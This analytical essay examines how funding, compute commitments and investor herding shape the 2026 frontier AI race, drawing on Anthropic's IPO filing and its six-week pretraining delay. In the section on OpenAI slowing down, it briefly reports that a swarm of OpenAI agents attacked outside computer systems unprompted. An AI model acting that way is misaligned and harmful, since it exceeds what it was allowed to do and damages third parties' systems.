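Most of these labs are not yet competitors of the kind the race models describe. Even Safe Superintelligence's round, one of the quarter's two largest, was less than a tenth the size of Anthropic's in the spring. Rules may also favour the leaders. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that in August the government agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and kept the details private, which annoyed smaller labs.

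Rivals may stay out for reasons other than a lack of money. Choi and colleagues show that a firm may delay entry to learn from a rival's experience, so there can be too little early entry as well as too much. Venture investors also can't stop every lab from racing by refusing to fund it, since Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX fund their own labs.

The effect of an extra lab on risk is uncertain. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three raises the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and a fourth lab adds 6. In Polborn's model, another lab can lower the risk. Even if Gan's numbers are right, a fund that turns away a fourth lab makes the race safer only if nobody else backs that lab, and a promising lab in 2026 could ask many other investors.

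## How funding obligations push labs to hurry or let them wait

The race models assume that a lab has no prior commitments when it chooses its speed. By the time a real lab chooses, it has promised growth to its investors, valuable shares to its staff and hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers. Those promises could make slowing down expensive even with no rival close behind. But the money that came with them could also let a lab wait through a year of slow growth. Anthropic's listing documents from the autumn of 2026 give figures for these promises. In November the company delayed its next model, which provides a first, fairly weak test of the two effects.

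### What a high valuation requires

Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026 was about 20 times its run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic (2026) put that revenue at just over $47 billion when it announced the round. Investors pay that much only if they expect rapid growth. If they want a return of 15 percent a year for five years, and the company then trades at ten times its revenue, it would have to be worth about $1.94 trillion and sell about $194 billion a year, roughly four times its run rate in May.

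On these assumptions, if every future sale came six weeks later than planned and nothing else changed, the company would be worth only about 1.6 percent less, or $15 billion. It would lose more if customers moved to another lab during those six weeks and stayed there. A high valuation therefore pushes a lab to hurry mostly because it has rivals.

OpenAI seems to depend more on new funding. It raised $122 billion in March at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, according to the website anintent. An investment memo by Galileo Research (2026) cites leaked forecasts, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI will spend $121 billion on training in 2028 and won't have positive free cash flow until after 2030. At that rate, the whole March round would pay for about one year of training. OpenAI would have to sell shares or borrow again, probably several times, and each time investors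 could ask why growth had slowed. But such forecasts become outdated quickly. The same leak showed Anthropic becoming profitable in 2028 or 2029, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

Labs also pay their staff partly in shares. The research company Sacra puts Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin at minus 3 percent in the ordinary accounts, and at 15 percent without share-based pay and a charge of about $2 billion for matching donations. The gap implies share-based pay of roughly $1.1 billion for the quarter. A fall in the share price therefore cuts staff pay and makes it easier for rivals to hire them.

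Employees who own shares in their lab can still support slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research everywhere. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An industry-wide slowdown would presumably hurt their shares much less than one at their own lab. Caution may even help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival labs became interested in the practice when candidates told them this. Amodei has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because labs compete so hard for a few thousand people.

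### Computing power that a lab must pay for

The largest promises are compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years. A lab often has to pay for this capacity whether or not it uses it. Estimates of Anthropic's total rose with each version of its prospectus. After the first filing on October 26, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A week later, Anthropic gave a figure of $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The November 10 version raised it to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

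Three cloud companies account for $276 billion of this. Sean (2026) sets out the terms of their contracts in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The financial firm InterCapital describes a fourth contract, with SpaceX, as it stood in May.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | Average per year, $ billion | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 | It pays the shortfall |
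| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 | It pays the shortfall, unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 | It can cancel only capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, or after a breach |
| SpaceX (May terms) | up to 45 | to May 2029 | 15.0 | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

The SpaceX commitment has probably grown since May. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports a combined minimum of $389.9 billion for these four suppliers in the October filing. Subtracting the other three leaves about $120 billion for SpaceX. The 90-day exit may not cover the increase.

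Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, according to Kahn, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic told investors in the filing that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

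A lab could keep more freedom by renting computing power for short periods, but it would pay more for each chip. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power this way in the third quarter. Rijo reports that this expense and the donation charge were the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Buying too little is also risky, because customers who can't get service go elsewhere. In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

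Other companies do much of the borrowing behind this capacity. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Builders can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay the rent. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one reported deal, in which a company set up for the purpose would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom would protect some lenders if the chips lost too much value.

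Unlike shareholders, lenders earn the same interest whether the lab comes first or third, so they gain nothing from a race. They need the lab to pay its rent on time, so a long drop in sales should worry them much more than a delay in research.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Anthropic's deal with Amazon shows how a supplier can tie its investment to purchases. According to InterCapital, Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when it promised up to $25 billion more in April 2026, with $5 billion at once and the rest in stages. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article that draws on Amazon's quarterly report, also describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

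Anthropic gets cash now and a claim on scarce capacity. Amazon gets a large customer for the chips it designs, a stake that gains value if Anthropic does well, and orders it can show its shareholders. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitment makes up about 19 percent of everything Amazon's cloud customers have contracted to buy. Equipment makers financed their customers in a similar way during the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

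Amazon's $25 billion investment would cover only a little over two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Amazon, so customers or other investors have to supply the rest. But each dollar of new investment came with more than four dollars of required purchases, while money from a pension fund comes with no such requirement. A lab that raises money from its suppliers therefore has more cash now but less freedom to cut its computing bill later, which makes this the kind of funding least likely to let a lab wait.

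Suppliers may also prefer speed, since they sell more when labs expand quickly. Most of Anthropic's strategic partners hold shares without votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), so any pressure from them has to come through contracts or persuasion. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed slowing down two days before Amodei called for it in September, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Huang's position fits Nvidia's interests, but he may simply think the danger is smaller, and the head of Microsoft, which also sells computing power to labs, sided with Amodei.

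### The price of a six-week delay

If $800 billion of commitments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $80 billion a year. By this rough estimate, it would owe about $9.2 billion over a six-week delay, or 7 percent of the $131 billion it had in hand.

The November filing includes a payment schedule, which somewhat lowers the estimate of the near-term cost. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Six weeks of payments at that rate come to $8.2 billion, about 6 percent of the cash, or a little under 4 percent counting the $81 billion from the flotation.

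The burden gets much heavier later. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, which leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months from October 2027, or $117 billion a year. Six weeks would then cost $13.5 billion. After 2030 the average drops to about $30 billion a year, though Anthropic will surely sign more contracts that raise it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. To keep that share while paying $117 billion a year, it would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The commitments therefore give Anthropic much more reason to avoid several years of slow growth than to avoid a six-week pause.

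The $8.2 billion still overstates the cost of a training delay, because the same chips can serve customers, and demand has been strong enough to use them. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was so short of capacity that it rented some from SpaceX that xAI's chatbot had not needed.

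A delay could save some money if chips meant for training replaced some of Anthropic's short-term computing. That computing cost $5 billion over 13 weeks in the third quarter, or $2.3 billion per six weeks. The saving assumes that the training chips suit customers' work and that the short-term contracts can lapse, neither of which is certain. The main cost of a delay comes later, from sales lost to a rival's model before the new model reaches the market.

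### Whether plentiful money buys patience

The hopeful view is that a rich lab can wait. By Sean's count, Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, 2.1 times what it owed over the following year. It didn't need a new funding round soon, and its operations had generated $6.6 billion in net cash over nine months. Its founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so impatient shareholders can't easily take control, though they can sell their shares.

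Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also admits that while a leading lab can do more to raise safety standards elsewhere, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this amounts to running two races at once, and that the standards at the end of the safety race are still far too low.

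So far, more funding has not coincided with slower development. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 5 carried by ABC News, says that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. It also raised by far the most money in the year it sped up. Funding probably doesn't fully explain the acceleration, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research.

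OpenAI's finances look weaker than Anthropic's, and it expects years of negative cash flow, yet it was willing to slow down first. In August it slowed the development and release of new models over concerns about security and alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match human intentions and values (Dupré, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, 2026). In September its head, Sam Altman, said that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's speed (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had an immediate reason for caution, since a swarm of its agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked. A serious enough incident probably affects a lab's pace more than its finances do.

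### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic was at first unwilling to slow down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus, along with a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI.

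On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei's two main purposes were to protect the model better against theft and to improve alignment, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

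The staff moves may set back Anthropic's capability work more than the delay does, because chips can go back to training in January but researchers who change fields may not return. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

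Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of these steps. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so pretraining starts with better methods, which presumably make up for much of the lost time. The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept it up throughout a fast takeoff, pushing back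 full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Amodei calls a delay of six weeks very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring the delay against the gap between labs, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous systems will arrive. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic probably lost only a little of its lead by waiting. This delay therefore isn't evidence of whether the company's obligations would have prevented one that lost it much more.

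Anthropic announced its slowdown just after raising $81 billion, which fits the idea that funding lets a lab wait, but the timing also fits other explanations. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic had also warned investors in early November that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, OpenAI's leaders wrote a few hours after the announcement that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

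### Why the rise in Anthropic's shares proves little

Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher after the announcement and closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45. 정 (2026) reports in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that some market commentary credited the safety measures with raising trust in the company. If that were the cause of the rise, the fear that investors punish caution would look exaggerated.

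Over the weekend, however, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, and on Monday Reuters reported a discovery of this kind. Shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8 to 12 percent. On December 5 the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* confirmed that unreleased models from both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A lab with such a model looks technically far ahead, and investors might well have bought its shares for that reason alone.

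The shares were also already recovering. They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. They then jumped on the Friday before the essay appeared (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). Other AI shares rose on Monday too, including Alphabet, which gained 7.4 percent, and the Nasdaq rose 1.45 percent.

Economists who study such events compare the day's movement with the share's normal swings. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish what was normal. Within a week of the first day's close, they had fallen about 15 percent without any announcement of a delay. Under the earlier assumptions, a six-week delay with no other effects should lower the company's value by 1.6 percent, which would be too small to detect among swings about ten times as large.

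Anthropic's decision in January should be more informative. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. An extension would shrink its lead further, and investors would have had several weeks to get used to the encryption news.

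## Why investors back the same companies

Anthropic could promise its suppliers $900 billion only because investors kept offering it money, and in 2026 most of the money investors offered went to the same few labs. The effect on the race depends partly on why they chose the same ones. If investors studied the labs independently and reached the same conclusion, the money will probably keep coming as long as the labs do well. If most of them followed a few early investors, the labs may have more funding than the evidence supports, and they could lose it suddenly.

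### What counts as herding

Herding means investing because others have invested, beyond what one's own information supports. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes an investor as herding if she would have turned an investment down without knowing what others were doing, but makes it once she learns that they are investing. Dropping a planned investment because others stay away also counts. Herding is hard to detect because nobody observes what the investor would have done otherwise.

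Investors can also make the same choice because they know the same facts. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and give the example of a rise in interest rates, after which many people sell shares without reacting to each other. Anthropic's announcement of its revenue in May 2026 could have had a similar effect if a hundred funds read it and each decided independently to buy.

The technology may also favour concentrating money in a few labs. If a competitive model costs tens of billions of dollars, ten labs with $6.5 billion each may achieve less than one lab with $65 billion. Investors would then back the same few companies even if they made their decisions independently.

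The test works poorly in this last case. Suppose a lab needs $30 billion to train a model, and $10 billion would buy nothing useful. A fund with $1 billion to spend should invest if it expects the other $29 billion to arrive and otherwise refuse, because other people's money makes the lab a better investment. The test would class this fund as herding, although it has made no mistake and hasn't ignored anything it knows. Bikhchandani and Sharma set such effects aside as unimportant in ordinary financial markets, but they matter a great deal for a lab that can't train a useful model with only part of the money.

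### How sensible investors can copy a mistake

People with no wish to conform can still end up making the same mistake by copying each other, because they treat earlier decisions as evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) both show how this happens.

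Suppose a lab is equally likely to be a good or a bad investment, and investors decide one after another whether to invest at a fixed price. Each investor's private research is right 70 percent of the time, independently of everyone else's. Investors see earlier investors' choices but not their research findings.

The first investor follows her research. If the second investor's research supports her choice, he makes the same one. If it doesn't, the two findings cancel out, and in this example he then follows his own. The third investor can therefore work out what both of them found. If both invested, she invests too, whatever her own research finds. Even if her finding is unfavourable, two findings in favour outweigh one against, and she is still 70 percent sure that the lab is good. The fourth investor learns nothing from her choice, so he and everyone after him are in the same position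 and also invest whatever their own research finds, a pattern called an informational cascade.

The first two investors are both right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third investor is in the same position as the first. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong choice in 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 percent, of cases.

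Copying helps each investor, because one who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30 percent of the time. But if a hundred investors pooled their research and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time. In a cascade, later investors copy earlier ones, so a hundred backers are no better evidence of a lab's quality than the first two.

The rule for an investor whose evidence is evenly balanced comes from Banerjee, who chose his assumptions to minimize herding. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, that investor tosses a coin. This makes a second investment weaker evidence, because it may reflect only the coin toss. The third investor still joins, though she is only 57 percent sure, and the crowd is wrong in about 25 percent of cases.

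Copying other investors helps less when the research is poor. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that if each investor's research is right 55 percent of the time, the crowd is wrong 43.4 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for an investor who decides alone. Research on which lab will be profitable in 2035 may not be right much more than 55 percent of the time.

Banerjee illustrates the waste with two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, by 51 to 49 percent. Of a hundred diners, 99 have private information that B is better, but the one who has heard that A is better arrives first. The second diner's information cancels the first diner's, so she goes by general opinion and picks A, and the rest follow. If she had acted on her own information, the third diner would have picked B. Banerjee finds that people might agree in advance to keep the first few from seeing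 each other's choices. A venture firm could do something similar by writing down what it thinks a lab is worth before asking who else is investing.

### Prices and hidden refusals

Cascades can start only if the price stays fixed as investors buy. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain why, using a result by the economists Avery and Zemsky. Suppose an investment is worth either +1 or −1, with equal odds, and research is again right 70 percent of the time. Once the first investor buys, the price rises from 0 to 0.4, the expected value given her research. If the second investor's research is discouraging, she values the investment at 0 and stays out. If it is encouraging, she values it at 0.69 and buys. She follows her own research in either case, so no cascade starts.

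Private funding rounds fall in between. Investors in the same round usually pay similar prices whatever order they commit in, as in the cascade model, but the price changes between rounds. Anthropic's more than doubled in three months in 2026, so anyone who copied the first quarter's investors in the second quarter paid more than twice as much. That should have discouraged copying, unless the newcomers overestimated how much the earlier investors knew. In Avery and Zemsky's model, herding returns when people can't tell how well informed the others are, because poorly informed investors may take each other for experts. Investors in private labs seem likely to make this mistake, since outsiders rarely know which funds have examined the accounts closely.

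Private rounds also make it easier for investors to herd into buying than into staying out. The cascade model assumes that everyone sees refusals as well as investments, but a fund that turns down a lab rarely announces it, so later investors see who invested but not who declined. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that in share trading the whole market can't join a buying herd, because every buyer needs a seller. That limit doesn't apply when a lab issues new shares, because nobody has to sell.

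### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

Most investors in labs manage other people's money, and their careers depend on looking skilled. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that this can lead managers to ignore what they know and copy each other, leaving the people whose money they invest worse off.

Consider two managers who decide in turn whether to invest in the same lab. Half of all managers are skilled, but nobody knows which half, not even the managers. A skilled manager's research is right 70 percent of the time, and two skilled managers always reach the same finding, right or wrong, because they see the same part of the truth. An unskilled manager's research is a coin toss. Limited partners, the pension funds and others who supply the money, see both decisions and the outcome, then estimate how likely it is that the second manager is skilled. If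 they believe that each manager followed her own research, their estimates are:

| Second manager's decision | Chance that she is skilled |
|---|---|
| Right, and the same as the first manager's | 64% |
| Wrong, and the same as the first manager's | 53% |
| Right, but different from the first manager's | 47% |
| Wrong, and different from the first manager's | 20% |

If both managers make the same wrong decision, the second manager's rating rises slightly above the 50 percent she started with, because skilled managers agree more often than unskilled ones and the partners put the shared mistake down to bad luck. If she alone is wrong, her rating falls by 30 points. When her research contradicts the first manager's decision, she can expect a rating of 58 percent if she copies him and 33 percent if she follows her research, so she copies him. Once the partners realise this, they can't learn anything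 about her skill from her decision, and her rating stays at 50 percent, which is still better than 33.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that this happened only if skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that it also happens when the mistakes are independent, unless the odds of success looked exactly even at the start. Suppose a lab already looks 55 percent likely to succeed and the first manager invests. If the second manager's research is discouraging, it offsets the encouragement from the first manager's decision, so she still sees a 55 percent chance of success. She wants to be right, so she invests. But if success would earn 50 percent and failure would lose everything, her clients' expected loss is 17.5 cents per dollar invested.

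For venture managers, missing a big success can do more damage to their reputation than backing a failure. About 80 percent of venture investments return no more than they cost, according to Stanford, and fewer than 5 percent return 20 times the money or more. In a fund with 30 equal stakes, a 20-fold return on one stake repays two thirds of the whole fund. Limited partners forgive failures because they are routine, but a manager who missed the one company that all the rival funds own has to justify that decision. The venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and sold its stake for $4 billion. A partner at Bessemer, another venture firm, turned down a chance to meet Google's founders in a friend's garage. Reputation therefore probably pushes venture managers towards popular companies even when they have doubts. Pay that depends on beating other managers has a similar effect,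 because matching their investments removes the risk of falling behind.

### What earlier venture booms show

Money flowing into venture funds raises the price of the companies they invest in. *Money chasing deals?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) found this effect after accounting for differences between companies and for stock market prices. The effect was strongest in the states with the most venture activity.

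Better companies might both attract more money and be worth more, so Gompers and Lerner used flows into buyout funds, which purchase established businesses with borrowed money. Pension funds and endowments often decide how much to invest in private companies as a whole, so when they put more into buyouts, venture funds tend to get more too, for reasons unrelated to the quality of new start-ups. Start-up prices still rose with these inflows, and the changes in valuation didn't appear to be related to how well the companies eventually did. This is consistent with venture funds having too much money for too few companies, but competing funds would bid up prices even if each had judged the companies independently.

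*Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2008) gives some support to the idea that investors respond sensibly to shared facts. Between 1975 and 1998, when the stock market gave encouraging signals, the venture firms with the most experience in an industry increased their investment in it the most, and these investments did not do significantly worse than others. If booms consisted mainly of uninformed newcomers following the crowd, the newcomers should have increased their investment the most.

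The most detailed evidence on outcomes comes from Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013). They followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had become of them by the end of 2010. They called a quarter "hot" if many start-ups received their first funding in it.

Start-ups from hot quarters failed more often. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20 to 35 percent. But the start-ups that went public were worth more. The same move added $54 million to a company's value at flotation, compared with a median value of $151 million. Companies from hot quarters also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often.

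Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that companies funded in hot markets failed more often, but the successful ones were worth more. Both effects were even larger when they isolated the increase in venture activity linked to buyout fundraising. They conclude that investors in hot markets fund riskier and more original companies. If herding had merely led investors to fund worse companies, the successes should have been smaller. Part of the change came from the same investors taking bigger risks, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that plentiful money makes experiments cheaper for early investors. Only experienced investors had bigger successes in hot markets, while less experienced ones had more failures without any clear gain.

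A wave of bankruptcies among AI start-ups would therefore be poor evidence of herding. The study also doesn't show that the largest AI rounds of 2026 were sound. It covers first investments in very young companies, whereas a fund that bought into Anthropic at $965 billion would need the company to reach $19 trillion to make 20 times its money. The study also measures how hot a market is by the number of start-ups funded. In the first nine months of 2026, the value of venture deals reached a record while their number fell by 23 percent, so a few labs were getting far more money with no sign that investors were funding more experiments.

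In *Boom and Bust in the Venture Capital Industry*, Lerner is less optimistic about booms and warns that too much money in particular sectors can make venture capital much less effective. The two views are compatible if some booms increase the number of companies and others only raise their prices.

Counting how many investors buy the same thing can't show how much of the overlap is herding, because the investors may all be reacting to the same public news. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) raises this objection to many stock market studies that used such counts. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that anyone can fully separate herding from a shared reaction to news without knowing what investors privately expected.

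### What investors were buying in 2025 and 2026

Venture firms promised their limited partners access to the leading labs more than skill in choosing companies, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). After several years in which funds had returned little cash to these partners, the firms offered them the prospect of very large IPOs.

Access was worth paying for because a small university endowment can't get shares by asking Anthropic directly, but a venture firm with the right contacts might. Selling access changes who judges the investment, though. A limited partner who hires a manager to pick companies pays for research into whether a company is worth its price. One who pays for access has already decided to own the lab, perhaps because other endowments do, and the venture firm has little reason to dissuade it. If investors herded in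 these rounds, some of the herding may have happened among limited partners, before any venture manager looked at a lab's accounts.

Limited partners also became more cautious about whom they backed. Stanford found that in the first nine months of 2025, established venture firms closed 12 percent more funds than newer firms but raised three times as much money. The staff who choose funds for a pension scheme have careers to protect too, and they are unlikely to lose their jobs for choosing a famous firm. But established firms have longer records to judge, so this preference could equally be sensible.

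Stanford wrote in December 2025 that AI was probably in a bubble, with much of the investment driven by "investor envy and fear of missing out on returns". The same note gives a business reason for the largest deals, which is that many other AI companies build their products on the leading labs' models. Both motives can influence the same fund, which might first consider a lab out of envy and then invest because of the lab's revenue.

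Suppliers invest early and conspicuously, but for reasons that other investors may not share. Amazon's latest investment in Anthropic, for example, required Anthropic to make purchases from Amazon worth more than four times as much. If Amazon makes a 25 percent profit on those purchases, it earns back the whole investment without selling a single share. A pension fund makes nothing from Anthropic's cloud bill, so it would be wrong to treat Amazon's investment as evidence that the shares are worth their price, and that mistake could start a cascade.

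### Telling herding from judgement

Profits don't show whether investors copied each other. Investors who bought Anthropic shares in May had roughly doubled their money on paper by early December, but copying could also have led to that gain. In the example where each investor is right 70 percent of the time, crowds that copy two investors are right 84 percent of the time.

Investors' reactions to bad news are better evidence of whether they are in a cascade. A cascade rests on very little evidence, so a little new evidence should end it. In the worked example, one public finding as accurate as a single investor's research is enough to make everyone rely on their own research again. AI investors have had several such shocks. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in early 2025, an Axios writer suggested it could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that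 had bet everything on frontier labs. In 2026 another cheap Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, raised the same worry. Then AI shares fell sharply at the start of November, two weeks before Anthropic's flotation.

Investors kept putting money in after each shock, which counts against a pure cascade. This better fits the explanation that they were responding to the same facts, since Axios notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic greatly increased their revenues after DeepSeek's release. But managers who herd to protect their reputations could also have stayed, because they have no reason to leave before their peers do.

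Comparing wealthy individuals who invest their own money with managers who invest for others would help identify herding driven by reputation. Both groups can fall into an information cascade, but only the managers have limited partners to impress. If the managers paid higher prices for the same labs, or kept buying after news that made the individuals stop, reputation would be the likelier reason.

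Since Anthropic's flotation, venture firms can no longer offer scarce access to its shares. This makes it possible to test whether limited partners were paying mainly for that access. If they were, they should now want fewer funds of this kind, except perhaps those that can still offer access to OpenAI.

The most direct evidence of herding would be in the investors' own files, since firms usually write memos before they invest. If a firm valued a lab at $400 billion one week and $900 billion the next, and the only news in between was a rival investor's commitment, the change would be hard to explain except by herding. A researcher could also ask funds to value a lab before a round opens and again once they know who has joined. If the lab can't train its model without a full round, some increase would be reasonable even without herding.

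On the evidence so far, investors probably chose OpenAI and Anthropic mostly because they saw the same facts, such as both companies' large and fast-growing sales, and because training is expensive. Fear of missing out more plausibly explains how much investors were willing to pay.

### Consequences for the race

If investors are herding, some labs have more money than their prospects justify, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that brings AGI sooner. Investors in 2026 also crowded into at least two labs, so no lab got a lead long enough to leave it room to be careful.

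Herding also makes funding unreliable, and a lab that knows this has a reason to hurry. It will want to raise as much as possible while investors are enthusiastic, and releasing an impressive new model is a good way to keep them enthusiastic. OpenAI expects to need outside money for years, so it is more exposed to this pressure than Anthropic.

If investors back the same companies because of a cascade, in which each treats the others' choices as evidence, their decisions are easier to change than if each had decided independently. Public evidence that a lab's models are dangerous, or a public refusal to invest by one or two respected funds, could change many decisions at once. Neither would do much if fund managers copy each other to protect their reputations, because those managers already ignore their own evidence. They would change course only if their limited partners started to judge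 them differently.

If investors aren't herding, they back the same labs because they expect those labs to be profitable, and they are likely to keep funding them through a scare. That should make it easier for a lab to slow down for a while without losing its backers. It also gives reformers fewer options, because telling investors to think for themselves achieves nothing if they already do. Reformers would have to change what investors stand to gain, for example through laws that make a lab pay for the harm it causes.

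## What changes when one investor owns stakes in rival labs

Investors who all back the same few labs end up with stakes in competitors. An investor with equal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic gains nothing when one takes profit from the other, and it loses on both if their race ends in disaster. It therefore has some reason to want a slower race, though it may have no way to slow it.

Economists call one investor's stakes in rival firms common ownership. Sequoia is a simple case, because it has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but sells no AI models itself. Google owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it. Google can therefore act on its interest in Anthropic by competing less hard, whereas Sequoia would have to persuade the labs to do so.

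### The main overlaps in late 2026

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to the final prospectus (summarized in Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). The often-quoted figures of 14.7 and 13.7 percent come from a preliminary filing that assumed a lower price and a smaller offering (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The banks then bought another 147 million shares, which probably reduced each stake by about 0.15 percentage points.

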